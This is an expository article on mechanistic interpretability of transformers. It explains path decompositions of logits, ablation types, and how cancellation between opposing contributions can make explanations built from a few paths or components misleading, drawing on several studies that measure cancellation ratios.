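# Cancellation and interaction between paths in transformers, and what they do to explanations built from a few paths

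## How is a transformer's output written as a sum over paths?

A transformer is the type of neural network behind almost all large language models. It takes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and scores every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next one. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability use a network's weights and internal activity to work out how it computes such scores. They often write a score as a sum, with one term for each path that information can take from input to output. Even a small model has far more paths than anyone could examine, so an explanation usually keeps a few and drops the rest. This is safe if the dropped terms add up to little and the kept terms would not change without them, but writing the score as a sum guarantees neither condition.

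### The parts of the model

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) set out the scheme that later work on paths builds on. The network first turns each token into a vector, its embedding. This is the starting value of the residual stream, a vector kept at each position in the text. Each layer reads that vector and adds something to it, so a later layer can remove what an earlier one wrote only by adding its negative.

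Each attention layer has several attention heads that run in parallel and carry information from earlier positions to the current one. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers apply a nonlinear function to the input at each position separately. After the last layer, the model normalises the residual stream, mostly by dividing it by a measure of its size, and multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix. This gives one number, called a logit, for each vocabulary token. A softmax function (exponentiate, then divide by the total) turns logits into probabilities. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change these probabilities, so researchers usually track the logit difference, which is the correct token's logit minus that of a chosen wrong token. A difference of *d* makes the correct token e<sup>*d*</sup> times as probable as the wrong one.

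A common example is indirect object identification (IOI), which *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied in GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with twelve layers of twelve heads each. The model receives "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary", the name that is not the subject of the last clause. The logit difference here is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Over 100,000 such sentences it averaged 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1, and the right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of them. The logit difference leaves out every other word, and the right name's probability averaged only 49%. Researchers still use the task, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% accuracy for the same model. That figure is presumably lower because the right name must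 score higher than every other token in the vocabulary, not just the other name. GPT-2 small is tiny by current standards, and findings about it may not hold in larger models.

### Multiplying out the layers

At position *i*, an attention head multiplies the residual vector $x_j$ at each available position *j* by a value matrix $W_V$, averages the results with weights $A_{ij}$ (the head's attention pattern), and multiplies that average by an output matrix $W_O$. The head therefore adds $\sum_j A_{ij} W_{OV} x_j$ to the residual stream, where $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$. For a fixed attention pattern, this output is a linear function of the residual stream. If the stream is written as a sum, the head's output is therefore the sum of its outputs for each term, which is the only property the path expansion needs.

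Elhage and colleagues (their derivation leaves out MLPs, normalisation and bias terms) start from a model with no layers at all. Its logits at position *i* are $W_U W_E t_i$, where $t_i$ records which token stands there, $W_E$ is the embedding matrix and $W_U$ the unembedding matrix. One attention layer adds a term for each head *h*:

$$\text{logits}_i = W_U W_E\, t_i + \sum_h \sum_j A^h_{ij}\, W_U W^h_{OV} W_E\, t_j$$

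The first term is the direct path, which runs from the embedding to the unembedding without passing through a head. It depends only on the current token, so it can only capture which tokens tend to come next, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Each head's term raises or lowers logits based on earlier tokens.

In a two-layer model the second layer reads a stream that is already a sum, the embedding plus whatever the first-layer heads wrote. Suppose each layer has one head, and let *a* and *b* stand for what the first and second heads do to the stream. The two layers together apply

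$$(1 + b)(1 + a) = 1 + a + b + ba$$

The 1 is the direct path again, and *a* and *b* are the paths through a single head. The product *ba* is new. The first head moves information to some position, and the second head picks it up there and moves it on. Elhage and colleagues name such a pair a virtual attention head, because it has an attention pattern of its own, $A^{h_2}A^{h_1}$, and an output-value matrix of its own, $W^{h_2}_{OV}W^{h_1}_{OV}$. With several heads per layer, the full expansion has one of these terms for every pair:

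$$\sum_{h_1,h_2} \sum_j (A^{h_2}A^{h_1})_{ij}\, W_U W^{h_2}_{OV} W^{h_1}_{OV} W_E\, t_j$$

*An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability* (2024) compares the sum over paths to a perturbation expansion in physics. The first layer's output acts as a perturbation of the original input, and the expansion collects terms of increasing order.

The number of terms grows quickly with depth. Two layers of twelve heads give 1 + 24 + 144 = 169 paths, and each further layer multiplies the count by 13. Twelve such layers, as in GPT-2 small, give about 23 trillion paths, not counting those that pass through an MLP.

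### When the sum is exact

The expansion treats the attention patterns as constants, but in a real run each head computes its pattern from the stream with a softmax. Elhage and colleagues therefore run the model twice. The first run records every pattern, and the second uses the recorded patterns instead of computing new ones. In the second run, the logits are a linear function of the input tokens.

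Normalisation needs similar treatment. Subtracting the mean is linear, but dividing by the size of the vector is not. The division scales every path through that point by the same factor, so the sum stays exact as long as this factor keeps the value it had on the prompt. But every layer normalises its own input, so paths through different layers are scaled by different factors, and Elhage and colleagues warn that this makes the paths' sizes hard to compare.

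MLPs are the harder obstacle, because their nonlinear function of a sum is not the sum of its values on the parts. One way out is to stop the expansion there and let each MLP's output stand as a term of its own, without asking which earlier components produced it. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, do this for models of three to four billion parameters that label sentences after seeing a dozen examples. Let *e* be the embedding, $a_i$ the output of head *i*, $m_l$ the output of MLP *l*, *ρ* the observed size of the final stream, and *w* the direction in the stream that favours the correct label *y* over the wrong label *y′*. Then

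$$\text{logit}(y) - \text{logit}(y') = \frac{w \cdot e + \sum_i w \cdot a_i + \sum_l w \cdot m_l}{\rho}$$

On real prompts, the two sides of the identity agreed with a mean error of 0.045 nats in Qwen3-4B and 0.048 in SmolLM3-3B (a nat is the natural-logarithm unit used for logits). *Natural Ungrokking* (2026) applies the same identity to the gap between the logits of "she" and "he". These sums have one term for each component that is the last writer on a path, and they don't show where that component got its information.

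The other approach is to linearise the MLPs. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replace them with transcoders, which are trained to reproduce an MLP's output from a small number of active features. They then add back the transcoders' errors on the given prompt and fix attention patterns and normalisation factors at their observed values. The rebuilt model gives exactly the original output on that prompt, and the input to each feature is exactly the sum of contributions from earlier features, embeddings and error terms. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses this construction on Qwen3 language models, and *DifFRACT* (2026) extends it to a diffusion model with image and text streams. The exact match on one prompt is limited evidence that the rebuilt model works like the original. Ameisen and colleagues note that it may reach the same output by a different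 mechanism, and they compare their construction to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point but diverges from it elsewhere.

Holding the attention patterns fixed also ties the sum to a single prompt, because a different prompt produces different patterns. From the second layer on, a head computes its pattern from a stream that earlier heads have already written to, so earlier outputs help determine the coefficients $A_{ij}$ as well as the vectors they multiply. For example, an induction head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, and copies it. It can find that token because a head in an earlier layer has written to each position which token came before it. The induction head can't work without that earlier head, but this influence runs through the induction head's pattern, so it appears in the expansion only in the fixed values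 of the coefficients. Something similar may have happened when Ameisen and colleagues traced how a model completes an acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group". The word "National" had almost no influence in their graph, and they suspect that it acts mainly on attention patterns, which the graph doesn't explain.

### Components, edges and paths

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) defines a component as anything that adds its output to the residual stream: a head, an MLP, a single neuron or, for convenience, the embedding. An edge connects one component's output to another's input. A path is a chain of edges from the model's input to its output.

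The difference matters because a claim about paths can be more specific than a claim about components. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, illustrate it with a network of two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, each of which adds to the stream. Written out in full, the output is

$$f_1(f_0(x) + x) + f_0(x) + x$$

The input *x* occurs four times, once for each path. Suppose both layers matter but $f_1$ makes no use of what $f_0$ wrote. No list of important components can express that. A list of paths can, by leaving out the one that runs through $f_0$ and then $f_1$. (If $f_1$ is nonlinear, the two paths that enter it still count as separate routes, but they no longer contribute separate terms to a sum.)

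The three units also differ enormously in number. Ignoring MLPs and token positions, GPT-2 small has 144 heads, a little under ten thousand edges (one per connected pair of heads, plus those from the embedding and to the output) and the 23 trillion paths already mentioned. Many studies settle for edges. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, unroll a two-layer transformer, MLPs included, into a graph and test its edges one at a time, with separate edges for a head's queries, keys and values. Ameisen and colleagues use the word differently. In their graphs, an edge between two features is already a sum over every linear path that connects them.

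### Contributions, effects and ablations

A path's contribution is the signed amount it adds to a chosen output, here usually the logit difference. In the IOI example, a positive contribution favours "Mary" over "John". A component's contribution is defined the same way. On Gao and Gao's prompts, Qwen3-4B's logit difference averaged +0.68 nats. The heads in the last six layers contributed +0.66, the heads in layers 21 to 29 contributed +0.14, and the late MLPs contributed −0.11.

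Such a number covers only what a component writes straight into the final sum. The direct effect of changing a component is the change in the output that its own write causes while all later components stay fixed. *Successor Heads* (2023) computes it by subtracting the head's output from the stream at the end of the model and adding a substitute there. The total effect is the change in the output when the substitution is made at the head itself and everything after it recomputes. The two can differ considerably. Rushing and Nanda give the example of a head with a direct effect of 0.5 on the correct logit, whose removal lowers that logit by only 0.2 because later components change their outputs. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) points out that the direct and total effects can even have opposite signs, since a later head may cancel what the first one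 wrote.

Published figures often fall between the two. Wang and colleagues count a head's influence as direct if it passes through MLPs but through no other head. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* also counts influence that passes through attention as direct, provided the attention patterns are held fixed. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) removes a head and keeps all attention patterns as recorded, so the removal can affect later heads only through their value vectors. Comparing figures across papers is risky without checking which paths each one includes.

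Measuring either effect requires replacing the component's output with something else, which is called ablation. Zero ablation replaces it with a vector of zeros, mean ablation with the component's average output over a set of prompts, and resample ablation with the component's output on another prompt. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains the difference between zero and mean ablation by splitting a head's output into its average and its deviation from that average on the current prompt. Zero ablation removes both parts, and mean ablation removes only the deviation.

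The choice between zero and mean ablation can affect the results. Wang and colleagues found zero ablation noisy, perhaps because later components rely on a head's average output as a constant background. They instead used means over sentences with the same templates as the IOI sentences but three unrelated names, to keep the grammar but remove the information that a name is repeated. Means over IOI sentences would have kept that information, since one name occurs twice in all of them. *Thinking Sparks!* uses zero ablation because mean ablation barely distinguished one group of heads from another in pilot runs on a small reasoning model. It treats a large drop in performance as evidence only that the heads are necessary under complete removal.

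### What a short account claims

The full expansion has trillions of terms, so any readable explanation can include only some of them. In an early selection, Elhage and colleagues found that the virtual attention heads of a small two-layer model reduced its loss only slightly, and they advised concentrating on the direct path and the single-head terms, though they thought virtual heads might matter more in larger models. Wang and colleagues' explanation of IOI uses 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads. The pruning step of Ameisen and colleagues typically removes nine-tenths of a graph's nodes and loses 20% of the behaviour explained.

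According to Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, selecting a few paths means dividing the paths into important and unimportant ones and predicting that the output will stay the same when the unimportant ones receive a different input. Anyone who gives such a short account is therefore claiming both that the retained terms explain the output and that the omitted ones do not matter. The fact that the full sum is exact supports neither claim. Gao and Gao make the same point about their own decomposition, which they treat as bookkeeping. To test whether their chosen heads were enough, they had to replace the output of the other heads and run the model again.

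## How can a few large paths misstate a sum that contains cancellation?

Suppose a logit difference is exactly the sum of five path contributions, +6, +4, −5, −3 and +1, and none of the paths depends on another. The net contribution is 3, so the model rates the correct token about 20 times as probable as the wrong one. The gross contribution, the sum of the absolute values, is 19. The cancellation ratio is the gross contribution divided by the net, or about 6.3. If all five contributions were positive, the ratio would be 1.

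A short explanation would naturally keep the two paths that contribute most to the correct token, +6 and +4. They add up to 10, which is 333% of the net and would correspond to odds of about 22,000 to 1. Both numbers are correct, but anyone who saw only these two paths would think the model nearly certain, because the −5 and −3 that lower the logit difference are missing. Adding the last positive path increases the error, since all the positive paths together give 367% of the net. Whenever the net is positive, the positive contributions add up to (*R* + 1)/2 times the net and the negative ones to (*R* − 1)/2 times the net in magnitude, where *R* is the cancellation ratio. This much opposition is not unusual. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports opposing contributions with a median of seven times the net across 18 language models.

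### Ranking paths by size

One fix is to rank paths by absolute value, so that large negative ones are included too. The table applies this ranking to the five paths above and to a second set with the same sizes but different signs (+6, +5, −4, −3 and −1). Both sets have a net of 3, a gross of 19 and a ratio of 6.3.

| Largest paths kept | First set: total | Share of net | Second set: total | Share of net |
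|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 200% | 6 | 200% |
| 2 | 1 | 33% | 11 | 367% |
| 3 | 5 | 167% | 7 | 233% |
| 4 | 2 | 67% | 4 | 133% |
| 5 | 3 | 100% | 3 | 100% |

In the first set, the total moves from one side of 3 to the other, and adding the third path doesn't make it more accurate, because 1 and 5 are equally far from 3. In the second set, adding the second path takes the total from 3 too high to 8 too high. A longer list of paths can therefore be less accurate than a shorter one. The cancellation ratio is the same for both sets, so it can't be used to tell which case applies.

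A few paths can also match the net by luck. In the first set, +6 and −3 give 100% of the net, although they leave out three active paths that make up more than half of the gross. The total matches because the omitted paths, +4, −5 and +1, add up to zero. If the −5 path contributed only −2 on another prompt, the net would be 6 and the same pair would account for half of it. Different selections of paths can also give the same partial total. Keeping +4, −3 and +1 gives 67% of the net, and so does keeping +6, −5 and +1, though the two selections share only the smallest path.

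### How large the error can be

Write $c_i$ for the contribution of path *i*, *N* for the net, *G* for the gross and *S* for the retained subset. The error is the retained total minus the net, which is just the omitted total with its sign reversed:

$$\sum_{i \in S} c_i - N = -\sum_{i \notin S} c_i$$

A sum can't be larger in size than the sizes of its terms added together. So if the omitted paths hold a fraction *e* of the gross, the error is at most *eG*, and relative to the net

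$$\frac{|\text{error}|}{|N|} \le \frac{eG}{|N|} = eR$$

Omitting a given fraction of the gross can therefore cause an error of up to *R* times that fraction of the net. The error is largest when all the omitted paths have the same sign. For example, dropping only the −5 path removes 26% of the gross and leaves a total of 8, an error of 167% of the net (26% times 6.3). Keeping only the +6 and −3 paths omits twice as much of the gross but gives the correct total. A short explanation can therefore be accurate despite a high cancellation ratio, but we can't assume that the omitted paths are harmless. To guarantee an error below 10% in the example, we could omit at most 1.6% of the gross, and even the +1 path holds 5%.

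The bound depends on the combined size of the omitted paths, which can be large even when each path is small. A thousand omitted paths that each contribute −0.01 would lower the logit difference by 10, more than any of the five paths changes it. Even a small transformer has trillions of paths, so this is a practical concern.

Numerical analysts have long used the same ratio, which *Parallel Algorithms for Summing Floating-Point Numbers* (2016) calls the condition number of a sum, to describe sums that are hard to compute accurately. Rounding errors grow with the gross while the answer is only as large as the net, so when the condition number is high, small errors in the terms can cause a large relative error in the result. The ratio is undefined when the net is zero and becomes huge when the net is close to zero. In a model, contributions of +1.01 and −1 have a ratio of 201, which mostly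 reflects that the model scores the two tokens almost equally. Reports of the ratio should therefore include the gross and the net.

### How grouping paths hides cancellation

Most explanations list components rather than paths, and a component's contribution is already a sum over many paths. Suppose that in the first set above, the +6 and −5 paths run through one component, the +4 and −3 paths through a second, and the +1 path through a third. Each component then contributes +1. The net is still 3, but the gross falls from 19 to 3, so the cancellation ratio falls from 6.3 to 1. A reader who saw only the list of components would see three equal contributions in the same direction and could not tell that paths cancel inside two of them.

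Grouping paths of the same sign does not reduce the apparent cancellation. If one component carried the three positive paths and another the two negative ones, they would contribute +11 and −8, and the ratio would stay at 6.3. Merging paths never changes the net and never raises the gross, so a coarser description never shows more cancellation than a finer one of the same sum. The same holds for merging components. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) describes a language model in which removing one group of heads shifted the correct label's score by −0.25 nats and removing another shifted it by +0.29, so the two groups taken together would appear to have almost no effect.

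One remedy is to score a component by the sizes of its parts. *GAUGE* (2026), a method for classifying examples when some types of data are missing, adds up the absolute contributions of a feature's channels so that opposite signs can't cancel. Scored this way, the component with the +6 and −5 paths would get 11 instead of 1, but the scores would no longer add up to the output. In the example they would total 19, while the logit difference is 3.

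Cancellation inside a component occurs in real networks. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, studied ResNet-50, an image classifier whose channels each apply the same filter at every position in an image. They summed each channel's positive and negative contributions separately over positions. The two sums were closely matched in size in early layers and less closely in later ones. A single total per channel therefore probably hides more cancellation in the early layers.

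### Complete Path Contribution

Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, extended this kind of analysis from channels to whole paths. In their simplest networks, a path visits one neuron in each layer. To score it, they choose a baseline input, such as a black image, and move the input in a straight line from the baseline to the actual image. At each point on this line they take the derivative of each neuron on the path with respect to the one before it, and multiply these derivatives together. The product is the effect that a tiny change in the input has on the output through this path alone. Adding up these effects along the whole line gives the path's contribution:

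$$C_p = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial A_L}{\partial A_{L-1}} \cdots \frac{\partial A_1}{\partial A_0}\, \frac{\partial A_0}{\partial \alpha}\, d\alpha$$

Here $A_0$ is the value of the pixel where the path starts, $A_l$ is the activation of the path's neuron in layer *l*, $A_L$ is the output, and *α* runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual image.

By the chain rule, the products for all the paths add up to the full derivative of the output. Integrating this derivative along the line gives the output on the image minus the output on the baseline, so the path contributions sum exactly to this difference. The idea comes from Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) to score input features. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) states that an exact sum requires the network to be differentiable along the line and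 its gradient to be integrable. In practice, a computer approximates the integral in a finite number of steps. In Liu and colleagues' digit network, the resulting gap was under 1% of the output difference even with few steps.

Complete Path Contribution lets every derivative vary as the input changes, so it doesn't need to freeze attention patterns and normalisation factors as the transformer expansion does. But it explains a difference from a baseline, which someone has to choose.

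Liu and colleagues define the contribution of a neuron, an edge or any larger part of the network as the sum of the contributions of the paths that run through it. If a set of parts divides up the paths without overlap, their contributions add up to the same output difference, a property the paper calls hierarchical completeness. The neurons of a layer, the edges between two layers and the full set of paths therefore all have the same net contribution, so their gross contributions can be compared directly.

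### A toy network

A network with two inputs, *a* and *b*, shows what a neuron-level score can miss. It computes

$$d = a + b - ab$$

Each input reaches the output *d* both directly and through a middle neuron *c*, which supplies the product. With a baseline of zero, the direct paths contribute *a* and *b*, and the two paths through *c* each contribute −*ab*/2.

When *a* = −1 and *b* = 2, *d* = 3. The direct path from *a* contributes −1 and its path through *c* contributes +1, so *a*'s net contribution is zero. The paths from *b* contribute +2 and +1. An explanation at the level of inputs would attribute the entire output to *b* and drop *a* as irrelevant, although *a* is active and contributes through two paths with opposite signs.

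The equal split of −*ab* between the two inputs comes from choosing a straight-line route from the baseline. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods*, argue that credit for an interaction should go only to the features that take part in it, but this doesn't settle how to divide the credit among them. *A Mathematical Theory of Ranking* (2026) finds that, for a product of two inputs, the shares depend on the route from the baseline but the total doesn't. In the toy network, if the input moves from zero by changing *a* first and *b* second, all the credit for the product goes to *b*, and the net contribution of *a* is −1. In the opposite order, it is +1. The contribution of *a* therefore cancels exactly on the straight line, but not on every route.

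Liu and colleagues also compared their score with path patching, which gives one path the baseline input while the others keep the actual one. At *a* = −1 and *b* = 2, patching either path through *c* removes the whole product, an effect of 2, because the product needs both inputs. The four patching effects therefore add up to 5, though the output is 3. Keeping one path and patching all the others removes the product every time, and those effects add up to 1. The contributions from Liu and colleagues' score add up to 3, which is between these two totals and equals the output.

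### An active neuron that seems to do nothing

Liu and colleagues studied a trained network with three hidden layers of 128 neurons that recognises handwritten digits. One first-layer neuron is active on images of a 3 but adds almost nothing to the logit for 3. Either all its paths to that logit are weak, or strong paths cancel, and we can't tell which from the neuron's own contribution.

The neuron has 128 × 128 = 16,384 paths to the logit for 3, and their positive and negative contributions almost cancel. The positive and negative totals are each about as large as they are for logits on which the neuron has a large net effect, such as those for 9 (positive) and 8 (negative). In the second layer, some neurons pass on little of this neuron's effect because their paths cancel, and others because their paths are individually weak.

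Liu and colleagues chose this neuron because it was active but had almost no net effect, so it can't show how common the pattern is. They repeated the calculation for all 128 first-layer neurons, ten digits and ten logits. Splitting a neuron's contribution into 16,384 paths instead of its 128 outgoing edges roughly tripled the cancellation ratio, and networks trained from other random starting points gave nearly the same result. Some rise was expected, because a finer split can't lower the gross total. If the 128 paths behind each edge were of similar size and had random signs, the gross total would grow by roughly the square root of 128, or about elevenfold. The threefold rise is real cancellation, but it isn't evidence that the network's paths are organised to oppose each other.

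Liu and colleagues tested whether these totals correspond to anything the network does or only divide up a gradient. They patched all of the neuron's positive paths at once, then all of its negative paths, then every path. Across the hundred combinations of digit and logit, the output changed by close to the sum of the patched paths' contributions. The totals therefore roughly predict the effect of removing either half of a cancelling sum, at least when the whole half is removed at once.

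Liu and colleagues found similar opposition in ViT-B/16, a transformer that classifies images. They sorted paths through two of its layers by whether they went through an attention head or bypassed the heads in each layer. In their main example, paths through a head in both layers had only a small net contribution because their positive and negative parts were similar in size and mostly cancelled. Some patterns of contribution among these head pairs, which they don't claim to be able to interpret, changed sign from one image to the next, even within a class such as "pill bottle". A path that looks helpful on average may therefore oppose the answer on a particular image.

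### Earlier path scores in language models

Liu and colleagues describe the score for a single path as mathematically equivalent to an earlier one from *Influence Paths for Characterizing Subject-Verb Number Agreement in LSTM Language Models* (Lu, Mardziel and colleagues, 2020). That paper applied its score to a recurrent network, a type of language model that transformers have since replaced. The model had to choose the verb form that agrees with the subject when another noun came between the two. When that noun differed in number from the subject, as in "the boy behind the trees", it made a negative contribution along the same kind of path that carried the subject's positive one.

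When Lu and colleagues replaced the gate values on the intervening noun's main path with averages, accuracy rose from 87% to 93%. For singular subjects followed by a plural noun, it rose from 74% to 94%. But when both nouns were plural, the intervening noun's contribution favoured the right verb, and accuracy fell from 97% to 91%. The altered model was better at the task but a poorer description of the original model.

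In a follow-up study of the transformer BERT, *Influence Patterns for Explaining Information Flow in BERT* (2020), Lu, Wang and colleagues scored patterns, which are sets of paths that pass through the same sequence of nodes. They kept only the nodes on patterns from words with a positive influence on the correct answer and set the rest to zero. On a test of whether reflexive pronouns match in gender, the reduced model scored 99% and the full model 73%, although the kept patterns contained only about 2% of the paths and 22% of the positive influence. We would expect this improvement if the discarded paths mostly opposed the correct answer, but zeroing so much of a nonlinear network may also have changed the paths that remained. When the patterns also specified individual attention heads, accuracy on subject-verb agreement fell to between 56% and 70%, not far above chance.

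### Finding the largest paths, and a case where three sufficed

Paths are hard to rank when there are too many to list. For one input and a single gradient, a path's score is a product of derivatives. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so finding the largest products becomes a problem of finding the longest routes through a graph, which has fast solutions. This method no longer works when gradients are integrated, because each path's score is then a sum of such products over many steps.

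Liu and colleagues instead build paths one neuron at a time, starting from the input. For each unfinished path, their algorithm calculates an upper limit on the absolute contribution of any finished path that begins with it. It calculates this limit separately for each integration step to keep it tight, then extends the unfinished path with the highest limit. Once a finished path has a larger absolute contribution than every remaining limit, no path found later can have a larger one. On a laptop, the algorithm found the 100,000 largest of about 10<sup>28</sup> paths in a 12-layer network in 11 minutes.

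Choosing important components first and then joining them into paths works much less well. To find the largest paths in the three-layer digit network, a search through the most important edges had to list about 100 times as many paths as requested, and a search through the most important neurons had to list about 10,000 times as many. A strong path can run through neurons whose own contributions are small because other paths cancel it in those neurons.

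The algorithm is guaranteed to return the paths with the largest absolute contributions, but their sum may not be close to the output. It orders paths the same way as the table above, so the same errors are possible. Liu and colleagues report that in the three-layer network, less than 0.1% of the paths covered half of the output difference, compared with about 1% of the edges in a layer and nearly 10% of its neurons. By that measure, paths are the sparsest description. But the network has 1.6 billion paths, so 0.1% of them is 1.6 million, while 10% of a layer is 13 neurons.

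A few paths were enough for one purpose in a model that predicts the firing of 36 recorded mouse retinal cells from a film. The model has two hidden layers of 16 channels each, so grouping neurons by channel gives 256 paths to each cell. Liu and colleagues took one cell at a peak in its firing and compared the paths with its receptive field, a map of how a small change at each point of the film would alter the predicted firing rate. Three of the 256 paths added up to a map that correlated with the full one at *r* = 0.95.

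The three paths succeeded despite considerable cancellation, but this cell was an easier case than most. Its cancellation ratio was about 3, while the ratios across the 36 cells ranged from 2.7 to 12.8, with a median of 6.2, about the same as in the five-path example. The correlation also compares only the shapes of the two maps, so *r* would have been the same if the three paths had produced the right pattern at three times the right strength. The three paths explain well where the cell is sensitive, but the correlation doesn't show that they explain how strongly it fires.

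### Dependence on the baseline

All of these contributions are relative to a baseline. *Towards credible visual model interpretation with path attribution* (2023) points out that scores of this kind depend strongly on both the baseline and the route from it. Liu and colleagues tested the effect of the baseline for the nearly silent neuron by replacing the black image with a grey one, a white one and the average of all the images. The positive and negative totals barely changed, and the lists of the largest paths mostly overlapped by more than 80%. On a few images, though, almost every path changed sign. The neuron's activity on those images lay between its activity on the two baselines being compared, so it increased along the line from one baseline and decreased along the line from the other.

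In the retinal model, the median cancellation ratio was 6.2 with the average image as baseline, 6.4 with a black screen and 8.2 with a grey one. Cancellation therefore seems to be present whichever of these baselines is used, but its amount depends partly on what the input is compared with. The ratio is especially sensitive because it divides by the net. If the net in the five-path example were 2 instead of 3 and the gross stayed at 19, the ratio would rise from 6.3 to 9.5.

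Liu and colleagues ran their experiments on image classifiers and the retinal model, not on language models, where their exact search would be hard to apply. For GPT-2 small, they estimate that the neuron-level derivatives between a single pair of layers would take up 2.5 terabytes. Using whole attention heads would take less memory, but tight upper bounds are harder to find for groups of neurons, and grouping can hide the cancellation the method is meant to reveal.

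## How much do contributions cancel in trained language models?

The five-path example had a cancellation ratio of 6.3, and trained language models often exceed that. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Mark Oskin measured contributions to the predicted token's logit in 18 models of 124 million to 7 billion parameters. He trained six of them, and other organisations released the rest. In the median model, the contributions that lower the logit add up to seven times the net. Those that raise it must then add up to eight times the net, so the cancellation ratio, gross divided by net, is 15. In his main model, the contributions that lower the logit add up to twenty times the net, which gives a ratio of 41.

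The paper's main text and equations divide by the net contribution, but its abstract compares the opposing contributions with those that carry the prediction. Taken literally, the abstract's wording would mean that the opposing contributions are larger than the supporting ones and the net is negative.

### Counting the components behind a prediction

The main model has the architecture of GPT-2 small, and Oskin trained it from scratch on web text. He divides it more finely than into heads and MLPs. A component is one MLP neuron or one of the 64 channels of an attention head, and it writes a fixed vector $c_u$ multiplied by a single number $a_u$, its activation. The twelve layers contain 46,080 components. The contribution of component *u* to the logit of token *t* is

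$$\kappa_u = a_u \left\langle c_u,\ \frac{\gamma \odot (U_t - \bar U)}{\rho} \right\rangle, \qquad \sum_u \kappa_u = N$$

Here $U_t$ is the token's row of the unembedding matrix, $\bar U$ is the average row, *γ* is the learned scale of the final normalisation, and *ρ* is the size of the final residual stream. Subtracting $\bar U$ makes the contribution relative to the average token, so there is no need to choose a wrong token for comparison. The sum is exact when the activations and *ρ* are held at their observed values, but it leaves out the embeddings.

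Oskin ranked the components and counted how many are needed to reach 90% of a total, which can be the net, the positive contributions alone or the gross. The table gives medians over 115 predictions that the model gave a probability of at least 30%.

| Total | Components needed for 90% | Share of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Net | 53 | 0.1% |
| Positive contributions | 11,974 | 26% |
| Gross | 23,971 | 52% |

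The twelve released models show the same gap. It takes between 31 (OPT 125M) and 330 (Mistral 7B) components to reach 90% of the net, but between 3,291 and 210,394 to reach 90% of the gross.

### What 90% of the net covers

The count of 53 is small because the ranking starts from the largest contribution and stops when the running total reaches 90% of the net. In the main model, the total would pass 100% soon afterwards and reach about 21 times the net if every positive component were included. The 53 components therefore make up only about 4% of the positive contributions and 2% of the gross. The remaining 46,000 or so make up the other 98% of the gross, but they nearly cancel and add up to only a tenth of the net.

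A close match to the net proves little, as with +6 and −3 in the five-path example. If the positive terms add up to many times the net, adding them one at a time from the largest down will always reach 90% of the net, so reaching it can't show that the omitted components are unimportant. When the gross is 41 times the net, leaving out 98% of the gross allows an error of up to 40 times the net.

Oskin checked whether the choice of a 90% threshold matters. In five models, reaching 80% took 18% to 25% fewer components than reaching 90%, and reaching 99% took 16% to 25% more. He attributes this stability to the remaining components, whose contributions sum to almost nothing. The counts would be stable regardless, because the running total is still climbing as it passes 100%. In the main model, roughly ten more components, each adding close to 1% of the net, would take the running total from 90%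 to 99%.

Components that write the same thing at every position can distort the net. In another training run of the main model, four early attention channels wrote almost the same very large vector at every position. They dominated the net so much that one or two components accounted for 90% of it. After Oskin subtracted each component's average output, 94 components were needed. Ordinary models also have constant output, which accounts for about three quarters of both the positive and the negative contributions in the main model, half in GPT-2 and a quarter in the Gemma-3 and Qwen models he tested. The ratios of 15 and 41 measure contributions from a baseline of zero, so some of this cancellation may be between outputs that are the same on every prompt.

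All these counts include only what a component writes directly to the output. To find out what the 53 components depend on, Oskin repeated the count on the input of each neuron. About a dozen sources reach 90% of a neuron's net input, while reaching 90% of the gross input takes about a thousand times as many, compared with 452 times as many at the output. In a third of cases the net input was zero or negative, so the count was undefined. Tracing sources back connects a typical prediction to 736 components, or 1.6% of the main model. Small signed totals are a known problem in such tracing, and Oskin cites work by Chen and colleagues in which dividing by them at every step made a ranking no better than chance.

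### Removing the largest contributors

To test whether a prediction depends on the 53 components, which a count can't show, Oskin also removed the top-ranked components at the position of the prediction and let the rest of the model recompute. Removing 32 was enough to change the median prediction, and removing 128 changed nearly every prediction. Removing the same number at random changed at most 5%, so the largest positive contributors clearly matter as a group.

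The top-ranked components' contributions still overstated the effect of removing them. The predicted token's logit fell by only 42% to 50% of the contribution removed, because the remaining components partly made up the loss (self-repair). For 73% of predictions, removing some number of top-ranked components changed the answer, and the smallest number that did so had a median of 13. But in 28% of the cases checked in the main model, removing still more components brought the original answer back.

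Oskin also compared three ways of choosing which components to remove. He defined specificity as the fall in the predicted token's logit divided by the average absolute change in all other logits.

| Ranking used | Specificity, 4 removed | 16 removed | 64 removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed contribution | 3.6 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Absolute contribution | 2.0 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| Activation | 2.9 | 3.0 | 2.7 |

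The signed ranking is the most specific of the three throughout, so it is the best for finding components that support the predicted token, but the measure favours it by design. A ranking by absolute value includes large negative contributors, and removing those tends to raise the logit, which lowers the score. The low score doesn't mean the negative contributors are unimportant.

### Eight components that are enough

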